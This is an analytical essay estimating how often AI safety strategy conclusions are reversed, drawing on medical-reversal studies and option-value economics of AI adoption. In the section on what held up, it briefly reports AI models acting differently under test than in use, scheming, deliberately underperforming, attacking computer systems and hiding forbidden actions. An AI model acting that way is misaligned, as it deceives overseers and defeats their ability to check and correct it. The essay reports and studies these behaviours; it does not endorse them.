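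| Conclusion | Position in April 2026 | What went wrong | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy time mainly through companies' promises | Most policies were loose, and Anthropic had weakened its own | Mistaken conclusion | Reversed |
| Build useful research AI and control it with methods tested on current systems | The methods had lasted longer than some people expected | Nothing yet | Held |
| Turn AI's work into technical and policy solutions | People had put the least thought into this step | Execution | Not reversed |
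| Invest heavily in Anthropic | The company was competitive but employed most of the field's talent | Unsettled | Disputed |
| Move talent into evaluations | Institutes and company teams had survived, but results rarely bound anyone | Execution | Not reversed |
| Prepare ambitious research, such as interpretability | No line of work had paid off in a big way | Too early to say | Weakened |

Safety methods for current systems appear in the plan both as part of a step and as a separate line of work, so the table counts them once.

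The plan's clearest mistake was relying on the companies' promises. Several developers did publish safety policies, but *Have we already lost?* notes that many of these never mention withdrawing a model, and that xAI had plausibly broken its own by early 2026. Competition between developers was already intense when people made the plan, so its effect on their promises was foreseeable. The aim of buying time still holds. The author had become more hopeful about the less popular way of doing it, because Anthropic had caught up with OpenAI despite having less computing power.

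The investment in Anthropic is harder to judge. The author estimated that the company employed more of the field's talent than any other organisation in 2024, and a clear majority by 2026. This concentration makes sense if the plan is for Anthropic to lead, but it is dangerous if Anthropic is wrong about an important question or if its profits distort its judgement. The author also wrote that the community no longer really existed independently of the company, which one reader called an exaggeration. Another suggested a narrower claim, that only Anthropic and its close partners can affect the outcome. A third found that plausible for technical research, which is hard to do without access to the best models, but false for governance and public opinion.

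The plan also rested on a forecast that nobody could halt AI development soon. In February 2026 the campaign group ControlAI reported that it had briefed more than 150 British lawmakers in little over a year, and that 112 had supported its campaign on binding regulation and the risk of extinction (Alfour, 2026, *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*). This support weakens the forecast but doesn't refute it, because supporting a campaign is much easier than passing a law, and most of the leading developers are American.

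One of the six conclusions was reversed. Adding the weakened and disputed conclusions raises the count to three. Both rates are higher than Bostrom's, although his conclusions had ten more years to be overturned. One reason is that the 2024 plan named particular methods and a particular company, while Bostrom's list included broad items such as peace. Broad conclusions are harder to overturn, but they give people less help in deciding what to do.

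### Disagreement behind a single code

The interviews in *Big Picture AI Safety* took place between March 2023 and February 2024, shortly before the plan. They show that there was little agreement on some of the field's supposed conclusions.

| Proposal | In favour | Opposed or unenthusiastic |
|---|---|---|
| Regulate the development of AI | 7 | 2 |
| Slow AI down in some way | 3 | 1 |
| Campaign for a pause | 1 | 3 |
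| Make it a priority to reverse-engineer neural networks | 6 | 2 |

The questions were open, so interviewees who gave no clear view on a proposal did not necessarily disagree with it. Thirteen of the 17 gave no clear view on slowing down, so the number in favour could be from 3 to 16. For a pause campaign, it could be from 1 to 14. McLean chose the interviewees partly for their range of opinion and could not interview anyone from MIRI, so the figures don't describe the whole field.

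The interviewee Alex Turner would have preferred AI to develop more slowly but opposed the proposals for a pause, which he considered a panicked response to baseless fears. He counts as a supporter under Bostrom's sign for AI progress but as an opponent under a code for "pause AI". Nora Belrose, another interviewee, thought a pause would leave safety researchers with only weak models to test, make a sudden jump more likely when it ended, and drive some of the work underground. She wanted open models because she was more worried about a few people controlling AI than about AI taking over. A single code can't show that her objections are partly about what a pause would achieve and partly about which danger matters most.

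People who agreed on an action also had different reasons for it. Seven interviewees expected the first human-level AI to resemble the language models of the time. Two of them thought researchers should concentrate on language models regardless of how likely this was, because nobody can study a system that doesn't exist yet. Unlike advice that relied on the forecast, theirs would still have held if the forecast had been wrong.

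The interviews, which McLean published in May 2024, also help to date some objections to the 2024 plan. Three people complained that AI safety was too close to the leading companies, and Gleave wanted more voices independent of them. At the time, the plan called for investing heavily in Anthropic. If that investment proves to be a mistake, its foreseeability grade will be "stated in print".

### What held up

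People who worried about AI early were right about a good deal. Bostrom told GULAN Media (2026) that leading models could work out that they had reason to behave differently in a test than in real use, and that some could scheme or deliberately underperform. He said this was beginning to present problems he had predicted on theoretical grounds in *Superintelligence*. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, made forecasts for 2021 to 2025 that Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* calls eerily accurate. His team's later scenario, *AI 2027*, predicted the rapid spread of coding agents in early 2026.

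The early theorists also got things wrong. Nine of the 17 interviewees thought the field had relied too much on abstract arguments. Turner cited the literal-minded genie as an example of a failed assumption. Evan Hubinger defended the early theorists, saying they had no capable general-purpose models to experiment on, and said the best work had since become empirical.

Several hopes from 2024 had also survived when *Have we already lost?* appeared in April. Government safety institutes and most companies' safety teams still existed, and American voters of both parties remained sceptical of AI, though mainly because of jobs and electricity use. Safety methods that researchers had improvised for current systems still worked on much more capable ones. The author saw no sign of models pursuing coherent goals of their own or sabotaging their developers' work. AI systems have since attacked real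 computer systems and tried to hide forbidden actions, so this last entry needs rechecking sooner than the others.

A record of successful forecasts has the same weakness as a record of famous reversals. Kokotajlo is well known partly because he was right, and few people remember the forecasters who were wrong. To know how far to trust early warnings about AI, someone would need a list of everyone who gave one and when.

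People who correctly predicted how important AI would become still disagreed about what to do. Some founded rival companies, some joined them, and others campaigned for a halt. People can also agree on strategy while disagreeing about forecasts. In November 2026 Kokotajlo gave a chance of over 50 percent that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. The researcher Ege Erdil put the chance at about 20 percent. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), both agreed that the United States should stop antagonising China if a treaty on superintelligence might be necessary.

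## Calculating a reversal rate and its uncertainty

No reversals among ten conclusions over twelve years is hard to compare directly with one reversal among six over two years. A reader needs to know how uncertain rates based on such small counts are, and how much time there was for each conclusion to be reversed.

An invented count shows how to work this out. Suppose a field drew twelve conclusions and reversed four of them within twelve years. The observed share, p, is 33 percent. The underlying tendency to fail may well be different, just as a fair coin quite often lands heads only four times in twelve. The Wilson interval, a standard formula for small counts, gives the range of underlying shares that fit the result reasonably well:

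(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here n is the number of conclusions, and z is 1.96 for a 95 percent interval. For four reversals in twelve conclusions, the interval runs from about 14 to 61 percent. Many textbooks teach a simpler formula without the terms in z², but it fails when there are no reversals. For none in ten, it gives an interval from 0 to 0, which wrongly implies that the true rate must be zero.

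To turn the share into a yearly rate, assume that the risk of reversal stays constant over t years:

λ = −ln(1 − p) / t

With p at 33 percent and t at 12 years, λ is 0.034, or 3.4 reversals a year for every 100 conclusions that people still hold. Dividing 33 by 12 gives only 2.8, because it treats conclusions that have already been reversed as if they could be reversed again. The ends of the interval give 1.2 and 7.8 reversals a year. The chance that a given conclusion is reversed within ten years is about 29 percent, but it could be from 12 to 54 percent.

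### Two lists, four answers

The same formulas apply to Bostrom's ten signposts from 2014 and the six conclusions in the 2024 plan. The generous coding counts weakened, disputed and doubtful conclusions as well as clear reversals, so it measures how often conclusions had serious problems.

| List and coding | Count | Share | 95% interval | Yearly rate per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's signposts, strict | 0 of 10 | 0% | 0–28% | 0 (up to 2.7) |
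| Bostrom's signposts, generous | 3 of 10 | 30% | 11–60% | 3 (1 to 8) |
| 2024 plan, strict | 1 of 6 | 17% | 3–56% | 9 (2 to 41) |
| 2024 plan, generous | 3 of 6 | 50% | 19–81% | 35 (10 to 84) |

Under the generous coding, conclusions in the 2024 plan counted as reversed at about twelve times the rate of those in Bostrom's list. Some of that difference may be chance, since a single case changes the plan's reversed share by 17 percentage points. The plan was also much more specific than the list, so no single rate describes both.

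Anyone who still wants a single figure can pool the lists by counting conclusion-years. Ten conclusions over twelve years make 120, and six over two years make 12. If each reversal came halfway through its period, the strict coding gives one reversal in 131 conclusion-years, or 0.8 per 100. The generous coding gives six in 111, or 5.4 per 100. At these rates, 7 percent of conclusions would be reversed within a decade under the strict coding and 42 percent under the generous one. The result depends heavily on the choice of coding, which better arithmetic can't settle. Bostrom's list supplies about nine-tenths of the conclusion-years, so both rates mostly describe broad claims by one careful thinker.

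### Claims that fall together

The Wilson interval assumes that the conclusions are independent, but one surprise can overturn several at once. The rise of large language models weakened the premises of all four conclusions about which kind of safety research to do, so those four are closer to one failed forecast than to four separate ones.

Statisticians correct for this by estimating how many independent cases would carry the same information. If n conclusions fall into clusters of m, and the correlation within a cluster is ρ, the effective number is

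n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ).

A correlation of 0 means that knowing whether one conclusion was reversed doesn't help predict whether the others in its cluster were, and 1 means that either all the conclusions in a cluster were reversed or none were. For twelve conclusions in clusters of four with a correlation of 0.5, the effective number is 12/2.5, or 4.8. The best estimate for the invented field stays at 33 percent, but the interval widens from 14–61 percent to about 8–73 percent.

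With the same correction for correlation, Bostrom's ten signs are equivalent to four independent ones. Zero reversals in four is compatible with an underlying share as high as 49 percent, so the absence of reversals under the strict count is weak evidence that such conclusions last. Nobody has measured the actual correlation, but a coder could estimate it roughly by grouping conclusions that share a main premise.

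Conclusions can also be correlated because researchers imitate one another. In a reply to *What just happened?*, one commenter suggested that AI safety has no leader, so people copy its highest-status researchers without knowing their reasons. The commenter thought that many junior researchers had wasted their time on "control", the study of how to use AI safely even if it is misaligned, because they did not understand why senior researchers had chosen it. If this is common, twenty people who pick the same research agenda have made something like one decision. Reversals will then tend to come in bursts, so a decade with few reversals is weaker evidence of a low reversal rate than it would be if the decisions were independent.

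### Errors that push the rate up or down

Choosing memorable cases raises the reversal rate. MIRI's four main conclusions and the three about openness, pausing alone and staying behind the frontier include four clear reversals, or 57 percent. The two lists include one clear reversal in sixteen conclusions, or 6 percent. Differences in age and specificity explain some of the gap, and the bias toward famous cases probably explains much of the rest. The first seven conclusions are therefore useful as examples but not for estimating a rate.

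Hindsight usually raises the rate too. A coder who knows that a company later dropped a promise may read the original as firmer than it was. Hindsight also affects critics. Ngo had presented the work on human feedback as a predictable mistake. When a commenter pointed out that Yudkowsky had praised some of it at the time, Ngo moved a little toward thinking that it had been a reasonable bet that only looks bad in hindsight. To detect this bias, one coder can settle on the wording of each conclusion before learning what became of it, and a second can do so afterwards. If the second finds more reversals, hindsight is probably the reason.

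Vague claims lower the reversal rate because they count toward the total but can't be proven wrong. A conclusion may be too vague if nobody can say what would count against it. Ngo called the argument about a compute overhang unfalsifiable in one sense, since its defenders can always imagine a world in which things went worse. If three of the seven undamaged signs on Bostrom's list are this vague, excluding them raises the generous share from 30 percent (3 of 10) to 43 percent (3 of 7).

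Reversals that nobody has discovered yet also lower the calculated rate. Studies of medicine show how long it can take to recognize a reversal. Retraction Watch's *So how often does medical consensus turn out to be wrong?* (2011) describes a study by the physician John Ioannidis of medical claims that persisted after being refuted. In one example, papers commonly argued against the contradicting evidence for a decade after it appeared. *How quickly do systematic reviews go out of date?* (2007) followed 100 reviews of medical evidence and looked for new results important enough to require an update. Such results already existed at publication for 7 percent of the reviews, and the median time before a review needed updating was 5.5 years.

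An update is a much smaller change than a reversal, but the study's design is a good model for tracking strategic conclusions. The researchers recorded when each signal appeared and included the reviews that had not yet received one, so recent reviews didn't count as permanent successes. With the same design, a coder can check whether older conclusions keep failing at the same rate. If many failures come to light only after ten years, the 2024 plan's two-year record is far too short to judge whether it will hold up.

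### Money, status and changes of mind

Incentives can push the reversal rate in either direction. In *What just happened?*, Ngo complains about uncheckable claims of what would have happened otherwise, and that complaint applies to strategy in general. Since the future could go many ways, anyone who wants a particular answer can focus on the possibilities that support it.

Ngo includes himself in this. Money, prestige and closeness to power were a large part of why he joined OpenAI. When he reread an old post about the community's attitude to AI companies, he found he had strongly downvoted it, and he thinks he did so because he feared alienating OpenAI.

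If Ngo is right, incentives produce some reversals and prevent others. OpenAI gave up openness, and Anthropic gave up its policy of pausing unilaterally, after both policies had become expensive. But someone whose salary and friendships depend on a conclusion may never notice that it has failed. A coder can count the reversals that happened but not the ones that incentives prevented, so motivated reasoning may well make conclusions look more reliable than they are.

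Jan Kulveit, of the Alignment of Complex Systems group in Prague, agreed that money and status distort what people believe, and added that intelligence doesn't protect them because clever people find cleverer justifications. But he thought Ngo underestimated what people lose by resisting. In early 2023 Kulveit's group discussed several ways to make language models more capable, such as letting them write out their reasoning. The group published none of this and went back to theory. It received almost no credit, and for a time it struggled to keep staff and raise money. Decisions like this also seldom enter a record, because people leave no dated text about what they chose not to do. Sam Marks of Anthropic similarly argued that people looking back tend to overrate action because its effects are visible, unlike those of restraint.

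A commenter named Lukas replied that rationalisation was probably common, but wanted better evidence that it explained these decisions. One way to show this would be to prove that any honest count of costs and benefits came out negative, which Ngo admitted he couldn't do. Another would be to show that people's arguments were too weak or too changeable to be their real reasons, but Lukas was not convinced that this was true of the work on human feedback. Ngo wanted the community to treat arguments about unverifiable alternatives as rationalisation unless the speaker had shown unusual integrity. Lukas feared that this rule would exclude many good plans along with the bad ones.

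Lukas is right that a motive doesn't refute an argument, since a conclusion can be both profitable and correct. But coders can still learn from incentives by comparing changes of mind that benefited the holder with changes that went against the holder's interests. Of the four clear reversals among the famous cases, OpenAI's and Anthropic's removed a commercial burden, while MIRI twice gave up the project it existed to carry out. MIRI's changes are better evidence that a premise failed. Ngo also proposed that people should state the beliefs their decisions depend on and say publicly when those beliefs turn out to be wrong. That practice would help coders more than any statistical correction.

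The sizes of these errors are unknown, so we can't assume they cancel out. Choosing memorable cases has little effect on a list that a coder scores in full. Vagueness and late discovery do affect such a list, and because of both, the strict pooled rate of 0.8 percent a year looks too low. The generous rate of 5.4 percent includes doubts that may never become reversals, so it is probably too high for broad conclusions. A reasonable working estimate for broad conclusions is 1 to 5 percent a year, or about 10 to 39 percent over a decade. The estimate should be higher for plans that name particular organisations or methods, but six cases are too few to say how much higher.

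### How medicine counts reversals

Medicine has the best counts of overturned advice. In a typical case, doctors gave stroke patients thigh-length compression stockings to prevent blood clots in the legs. A trial with about 2,500 patients then found clots in 10 percent of those who wore the stockings and 10.5 percent of those who didn't. The stockings also caused more side effects.

Several groups have searched the medical literature for reversals. Ioannidis (2005), in *Contradicted and initially stronger effects in highly cited clinical research*, compared studies cited more than 1,000 times with later studies that were at least as large and as well designed. The oncologist Vinay Prasad and his group started from established practices rather than highly cited studies. They first read a year of articles in the New England Journal of Medicine, a count recalled in *In the Literature* (2013).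 Prasad and colleagues (2013), in *A decade of reversal*, then covered ten years of one journal and counted a reversal when an article found an established practice to be no better than a lesser treatment. Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues (2019), in *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals*, applied a similar rule to randomised trials and dropped cases that a systematic review had refuted. *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis* did the same for cancer journals.

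Other researchers began with the advice itself. Neuman, Goldstein and colleagues (2014) checked whether each top-grade recommendation in eleven American heart guidelines appeared in the next edition. Gholami, Khan and colleagues (2021), in *Recommendation Reversals in Gastroenterology Clinical Practice Guidelines*, compared successive guidelines on digestive diseases. Poynard, Thabut and colleagues (2010), in *Hirsch Index and Truth Survival in Clinical Research*, asked whether the main conclusions of articles on liver disease from 1945 to 1999 still held in 2009.

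| Source | What it counts | Overturned | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| *In the Literature* | 35 articles from 2009 | 16 | 46% |
| *A decade of reversal* | 363 tests of established practices | 146 | 40% |
| Herrera-Perez and colleagues | 1,644 trials of established practices | 396 | 24% |
| Poynard and colleagues | 474 conclusions about liver disease | 100 | 21% |
| Ioannidis | 45 highly cited claims that a treatment works | 7 | 16% |
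| *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis* | 495 cancer trials of established practices | 64 | 13% |
| Neuman and colleagues | 619 heart recommendations | 57 | 9% |
| Gholami and colleagues | 129 guideline topics | 10 | 8% |

Much of the spread in reversal rates comes from the choice of denominator. The 146 reversals in *A decade of reversal* are 40 percent of the articles that tested an established practice, 11 percent of all articles about a medical practice, and 7 percent of all the articles the researchers read. Another 38 percent of the articles that tested an established practice confirmed it. Researchers tend to run trials of practices they already doubt, so the 40 percent can't be applied to medicine as a whole.

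The reversal rate also depends on how a reversal is defined. Neuman and colleagues count a recommendation as downgraded or reversed if the next edition replaces it with a weaker or contrary one. They could not find another 67 recommendations in the next edition, and including these omissions raises the share from 9 to 20 percent. Anyone who codes strategic conclusions must likewise decide how to count advice that people quietly stop giving. Gholami and colleagues exclude a change if the new guideline recommends something else in place of the old practice. Under that rule, MIRI's turn from technical research to advocating a halt to AI development would not count as a reversal.

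Poynard and colleagues also separate false conclusions from obsolete ones, which made up another 19 percent. Bostrom's view of whole brain emulation may be becoming obsolete too, now that language models have come first. Clough's *Keeping up with medical 'truth'* reports that an earlier version of the liver survey put the "half-life of truth" at 45 years, equivalent to losing about 1.5 percent of conclusions a year. At that constant rate, 46 percent would still hold after 50 years, but the survey gave 26 percent. The formula above assumes a constant rate for convenience, so it may fail badly over long periods.

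These shares do not carry over to AI strategy. Doctors can give a treatment to a thousand people, withhold it from another thousand and compare the results, but nobody can rerun the 2010s without DeepMind, so more strategic mistakes will go unnoticed. Most medical reversals also show that a practice does no good, and doctors stop it, whereas the worst reversals in AI safety show that an action meant to help caused harm.

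The link between evidence and durability is more likely to carry over to AI safety. In the heart guidelines, 90.5 percent of recommendations backed by several randomised studies survived into the next edition, compared with 73.7 percent of those based on opinion. Most strategic conclusions about AI are opinion by this standard. Penn Today reports that downgrades seldom followed new studies and that many may have come from experts rereading old ones. Apparently, new arguments about existing evidence are common in cardiology too, although they seem distinctive of AI strategy.

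### Whether past reversals predict future ones

A past reversal rate is useful only if the future resembles the past. The pessimistic metainduction is the argument that science will err in the future because it has erred in the past. The classic case for it is the philosopher Larry Laudan's *A Confutation of Convergent Realism* (1981), which lists theories that explained and predicted a great deal before scientists rejected them, such as the theory that heat is a fluid called caloric.

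Like a list of famous reversals, Laudan's list is a poor basis for estimating a rate because it leaves out how many successful theories survived. Kyle Stanford's version of the argument in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006) is harder to dismiss. He argued that scientists repeatedly failed to think of theories that later scientists accepted, even though the evidence of the time supported those theories just as well as their own. Darwin and other nineteenth-century students of heredity each settled on a theory without considering some of these alternatives. Scientists today can't list the alternatives they haven't thought of, so they can't rule them out one by one.

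This worry applies closely to strategy, because people usually choose the plan that seems best among those they can think of. The four clear reversals among the famous cases only partly support it. One of the decisive arguments was in print from the start, two could have been derived, and one is disputed. So people often failed to find or heed an argument within their reach, which is easier to correct than the failure Stanford describes. But the record can't include arguments that nobody has thought of yet.

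Defenders of science reply that fields become more reliable as they mature. *How the Growth of Science Ends Theory Change* (Fahrbach, 2011) estimates that at least 80 percent of all scientific work has been done since 1950, and argues that the best theories have survived it. If we count by effort instead of years, the old failures seem to result from how little work scientists had done by then. A similar argument could be made for AI strategy, because far more people have examined its conclusions since ChatGPT appeared than in the previous two decades. Surviving that scrutiny should be some evidence that a conclusion will last. But effort helps only if it produces tests, and much of the new work has repeated arguments about events that have not happened yet.

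If AI strategy is maturing, conclusions from later years should fail less often than earlier ones did at the same age. This comparison only works for equally specific claims, so Bostrom's signposts can't be compared with the 2024 plan. The lifetimes of particular plans show no clear trend. MIRI's first strategy lasted about three years and its plan for a limited AI about seven, while Anthropic's promise to pause unilaterally lasted less than two and a half.

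Detecting a trend would take a much larger record. Suppose the reversal rate had halved from 4 percent to 2 percent a year. Over ten years, 33 percent of the earlier conclusions would be reversed, compared with 18 percent of the later ones. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance level, a researcher would need about 135 independent conclusions from each period. The two lists contain 16 conclusions in total, and those aren't independent.

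The causes of the reversals weakly suggest that the field is maturing. New arguments were a major cause of the reversals of conclusions from 2000 and 2015, while new evidence played a larger part in MIRI's reversal in 2023 and Anthropic's in 2026. This pattern would appear if the field were running out of surprising arguments and starting to learn from real systems, but with only four cases it could also be chance. Even if the field is maturing, the overall reversal rate may not fall. Competitors, governments and AI capabilities now change within months, so a conclusion can be better reasoned than any from 2000 and still go out of date sooner.

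## Calculating the value of waiting

Whether a reversal rate of 1 to 5 percent a year justifies delaying an important decision depends on how much people would lose by acting on a mistaken conclusion and how much they would lose by waiting. Economists have studied this trade-off since the 1970s, starting with decisions about land.

### Irreversible choices

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop a piece of wilderness when nobody knows how much people will value it later. Development is permanent, while preservation keeps both choices open. They showed that a planner who expects to learn more should place an extra value on preservation, which they called quasi-option value. This value comes entirely from being able to act on the new information, so it applies even if the planner doesn't dislike risk.

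*Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) uses the example of a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. Planners often replace an uncertain benefit with its average and decide as if the average were certain. Henry proved that this shortcut leads to irreversible decisions too often. The error is related to what economists now call the irreversibility effect.

Suppose a road is worth 10 and the forest in its way will turn out to be worth either 0 or 16, with equal chances. The forest is worth 8 on average, so building now gains 2 on average. If waiting a few years reveals the forest's value but reduces the road's value by 1, the planner has a 50 percent chance of building and gaining 9, and otherwise keeps the forest and gains 0. Waiting is therefore worth 4.5 on average, more than twice as much as building now.

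The OECD names three conditions for quasi-option value, the value of waiting for information: uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn. If any one is missing, waiting gains nothing. The OECD also notes that the costs of a policy can be irreversible, as when fishing companies buy boats that have no other use.

Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, gave the equivalent rule for business investment, that a firm should commit to a project only when deferring it costs more than the information gained by waiting is worth. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, showed that the option value of an all-or-nothing choice cannot exceed the value of information, so waiting has no option value if people learn nothing useful from it.

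### When better information favours committing

It seems to follow that the more people expect to learn, the more they should hold back. In *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, Epstein (1980) proved this for all-or-nothing choices. The prospect of better information never makes a complete commitment more attractive, because someone who has committed can't use the information. He got the same result for a planner who decides how much farmland to pave over for highways, as long as the total benefit is the sum of the benefits in each period.

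But Epstein also found cases in which expected learning favours committing more. One concerns a saver who will soon learn more about the returns on an investment. Spending money now is irreversible, so the saver has a reason to keep more of it until the information arrives. But better information also improves the saver's prospects, so the saver can afford to spend more today. In Epstein's model, the outcome depends on the saver's relative risk aversion, a measure of how strongly someone dislikes proportional gambles with their wealth. The saver spends less now if it is below 1, spends more if it is above 1, and changes nothing if it is 1.

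His other example is a company that has to order machines early but can hire workers later, when it knows more about the price of its product. If workers can easily replace machines, the company should order fewer machines and adjust by hiring. If machines and workers are mainly useful together, it should order more, because without the machines it couldn't expand if the price turned out to be high. An early commitment can therefore make later information more useful.

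*The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* suggests that these exceptions may be less common than economists once thought. The tendency to hold back applies when information is worth more to those who have kept more flexibility, but it fails when people are very unwilling to trade benefits in one period for benefits in another.

Launching a superintelligence that nobody could switch off would be close to an all-or-nothing choice, so the prospect of learning more favours waiting. But Epstein's result gives only the direction of this effect, so the gain from learning may still be smaller than the loss from delay.

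### A two-period model

Suppose someone is considering an irreversible act that gains 1 if the reasoning behind it is right and loses L if it is wrong. The chance of error is q. Acting now is worth

A = (1 − q) − qL.

The alternative is to wait for one period. Waiting costs a share c of the payoff and reveals an existing error with chance r. If an error comes to light, the person drops the act and gets nothing. Otherwise the person goes ahead. Waiting is worth

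W = (1 − c) × [(1 − q) − q(1 − r)L].

The part in square brackets equals A + qrL, because waiting avoids the losses from any errors that people discover in time. If A is positive, waiting is better than acting now when

qrL(1 − c) > cA.

The left side is the option value of waiting, and the right side is the cost of delay. If A is negative, acting now is worse than doing nothing, and waiting helps only if we might learn something favorable enough to justify acting.

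For example, if q is 0.3, L is 1 and c is 0.1, acting now is worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.40. If waiting has a 50 percent chance of revealing an error, it is worth 0.9 × (0.7 − 0.15) = 0.495. The option value adds 0.135 and the delay subtracts 0.04, for a net gain of 0.095. If the chance of revealing an error is only 10 percent, waiting is worth 0.9 × (0.7 − 0.27) = 0.387, slightly less than acting now.

The quantity qr is the chance that the conclusion is wrong and that people discover this during the period. We can estimate this chance from a historical record of reversals. In this example, waiting breaks even when qr is about 4.4 percent.

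If delay halves the payoff, waiting is never the better choice. Even if waiting were certain to reveal any error, it would be worth only 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35, less than the 0.40 from acting immediately.

The break-even point is very sensitive to the loss. These figures keep q at 0.3 and c at 0.1:

| Loss if the act is a mistake | Value of acting now | Break-even chance of a discovered reversal |
|---|---|---|
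| 0.5 | 0.55 | 12.2% |
| 1 | 0.40 | 4.4% |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.6% |

Doubling the loss from 1 to 2 cuts the break-even chance to about an eighth, because finding an error then prevents a larger loss and delaying gives up less expected benefit. When an act is barely worth doing, even a small chance of finding a mistake is a good reason to wait.

### Repairs, false alarms and longer waits

In the model, people abandon the act when they find an error, but sometimes they can fix it. A discovery then turns a loss of L into a gain of 1, so it is worth 1 + L instead of L. In the example, this cuts the break-even chance from 4.4 to 2.2 percent. If waiting has a 10 percent chance of revealing an error, it is now worth 0.414, slightly more than acting at once. So waiting is more valuable if people can use the time to repair a plan as well as to test it.

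Waiting can also lead people to reject a good plan. Suppose it reveals half of all errors but also leads people to reject a sound conclusion 10 percent of the time. The value of waiting then falls from 0.495 to 0.432, which is still better than acting now. If they reject sound conclusions more than about 15 percent of the time, acting at once is better. Because the later view isn't always right, a historical count of reversals includes false alarms as well as real discoveries, and may overstate the benefit of waiting.

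Waiting also has diminishing returns. If each period reveals half of the remaining errors and reduces the payoff by another 10 percent, waiting one period is worth 0.495, two periods 0.506 and three periods 0.483. The best plan is to wait two periods and then act, even though 7.5 percent of the original conclusions would still be undiscovered mistakes.

### Applying the historical rate

The historical rate can be turned into a limit on how much delay is worth paying for. Rearranging the inequality shows that waiting pays if

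c < qrL / (A + qrL).

If the period is one year and the other numbers stay the same, a 1 percent chance of discovering a reversal, the low end of the estimated range, justifies a delay that reduces the payoff by up to 2.4 percent. A 5 percent chance, the high end, justifies a reduction of up to 11 percent, so a year's delay isn't justified if it would lose a fifth of the benefit.

The length of the period makes little difference as long as the reversal rate and the loss from delay cover the same time. Comparing a reversal rate per decade with the loss from a one-year delay would make waiting look about ten times as useful as it is.

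The historical record doesn't supply every number in the formula. The value of acting now depends on q, which includes errors that nobody has found and that are therefore missing from the record. Reversals caused only by changed incentives should be left out, because they don't show that the original reasoning was wrong. The chance of finding an error also depends on what people do while they wait. A year of waiting should reveal more if researchers run tests and critics examine the plan than if everyone simply postpones the decision.

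### Adopting AI while its harms are uncertain

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) applies similar reasoning to a whole economy. Each sector can use an old technology or a new one that improves faster. If the new one turns out to have seriously harmful uses, which the paper calls a disaster, some sectors that have already adopted it will be unable to switch back. The damage grows with the technology's abilities.

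Society learns by watching. If the technology is dangerous, a disaster will eventually reveal it, so every year without one is mildly good news. In their worked example, the initial chance of a disaster is 20 percent, and a disaster that is going to happen takes 20 years on average. If none has occurred after t years, the remaining chance is

0.2e^(−0.05t) / (0.2e^(−0.05t) + 0.8).

This comes to about 8 percent after 20 years, 3 percent after 40 and 1 percent after 60.

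Acemoglu and Lensman found that the best policy is usually to adopt a new technology slowly at first, starting with the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage, and to speed up only once people are fairly sure that the technology is safe. In their example, they assume that damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output and that half the sectors using the technology can't switch back. If the old technology improves by 2 percent a year and the new one by 2.6 percent, full adoption should take about 40 years.

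If the new technology improves by 3.8 percent a year instead, full adoption should take almost 60 years. Faster improvement favors slower adoption because permanent damage grows faster too. At the model's discount rate of 4 percent, damage that starts at 1 unit a year and grows by 2.6 percent a year has a present value of 1/(0.04 − 0.026), or about 71 units. If it grows by 3.8 percent, its present value is 500 units. Fast growth also means that most of the benefits lie far in the future, so a few years' delay loses a smaller share of them.

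The result holds only for large damages. If the technology's benefits in a sector exceed the harm a disaster would do there, faster improvement is a reason for that sector to adopt sooner. Acemoglu and Lensman also found that private companies adopt too quickly when other people bear part of the damage. One remedy is to keep the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk of disaster has fallen far enough.

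Acemoglu and Lensman's figures are illustrations, which they urged readers to interpret with caution. Their model works only if the new technology improves at a rate below the discount rate, so it can't describe an intelligence explosion. It is more useful for explaining why fast progress can be a reason for caution than for setting a date.

Companies deciding whether to adopt AI face a milder version of the same problem. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) models a company that can deploy AI fully, wait, or run a pilot. Faster expected progress can make AI more attractive in general but make full deployment today less attractive, because the company might lock itself into a system that can't use later improvements. A pilot may then be the best choice, because the company learns skills it can transfer to a better system. The pilot's advantage shrinks if the installed system is easy to upgrade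 or if using it at full scale would teach the company much more than a pilot would.

### When people can learn only by using AI

The main objection to Acemoglu and Lensman's model is that it assumes information arrives at the same rate however many sectors use the technology. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) considers the case where people discover harms only through use. In the two-period model, r would then be zero during a delay, and waiting would be worth 0.36 in the main example, which is less than the value of acting now.

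Suppose AI brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods, but there is a 30 percent chance that it is harmful and also causes damage of 4 in each period. Its expected value per period is 1 − 1.2 = −0.2, so someone who couldn't learn whether it was harmful would never adopt it. Now suppose that using it everywhere in the first period reveals for certain whether it is harmful, and that people can then stop. If the second period counts for 90 percent as much as the first, adoption is worth −0.2 + 0.9 × 0.7 × 1 = 0.43, so the expected loss in the first period is worth accepting to find out whether AI is safe.

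Gans compared four cases. "Faster" and "slower" refer to adoption in the first period, relative to a world where nobody can learn. An optimist here is someone who would adopt AI without further information, and a pessimist is someone who wouldn't.

| How people learn | If they can reverse adoption | If they can't |
|---|---|---|
| By using AI | Faster | Slower for optimists; faster for some pessimists |
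| By testing it in a laboratory | No change | Slower for optimists; no change for pessimists |

Even when adoption is irreversible, a pessimist may want to try AI on a limited scale. Suppose the chance of harm in the same example is 26 percent instead, which is still just high enough to rule out adoption without learning. Gans's equations imply that the best first step is to adopt AI at about 47 percent of full scale. The trial then has a 47 percent chance of exposing any harm, and it limits the permanent damage from it.

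Gans is persuasive about harms that arise from how people behave. A laboratory test can show that a chatbot writes good essays, but not how schools and students will adapt over several years. A pause in which nobody studies these effects would achieve little. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, Economic Policy's summary of the paper, accordingly bases the case for a pause on learning during it.

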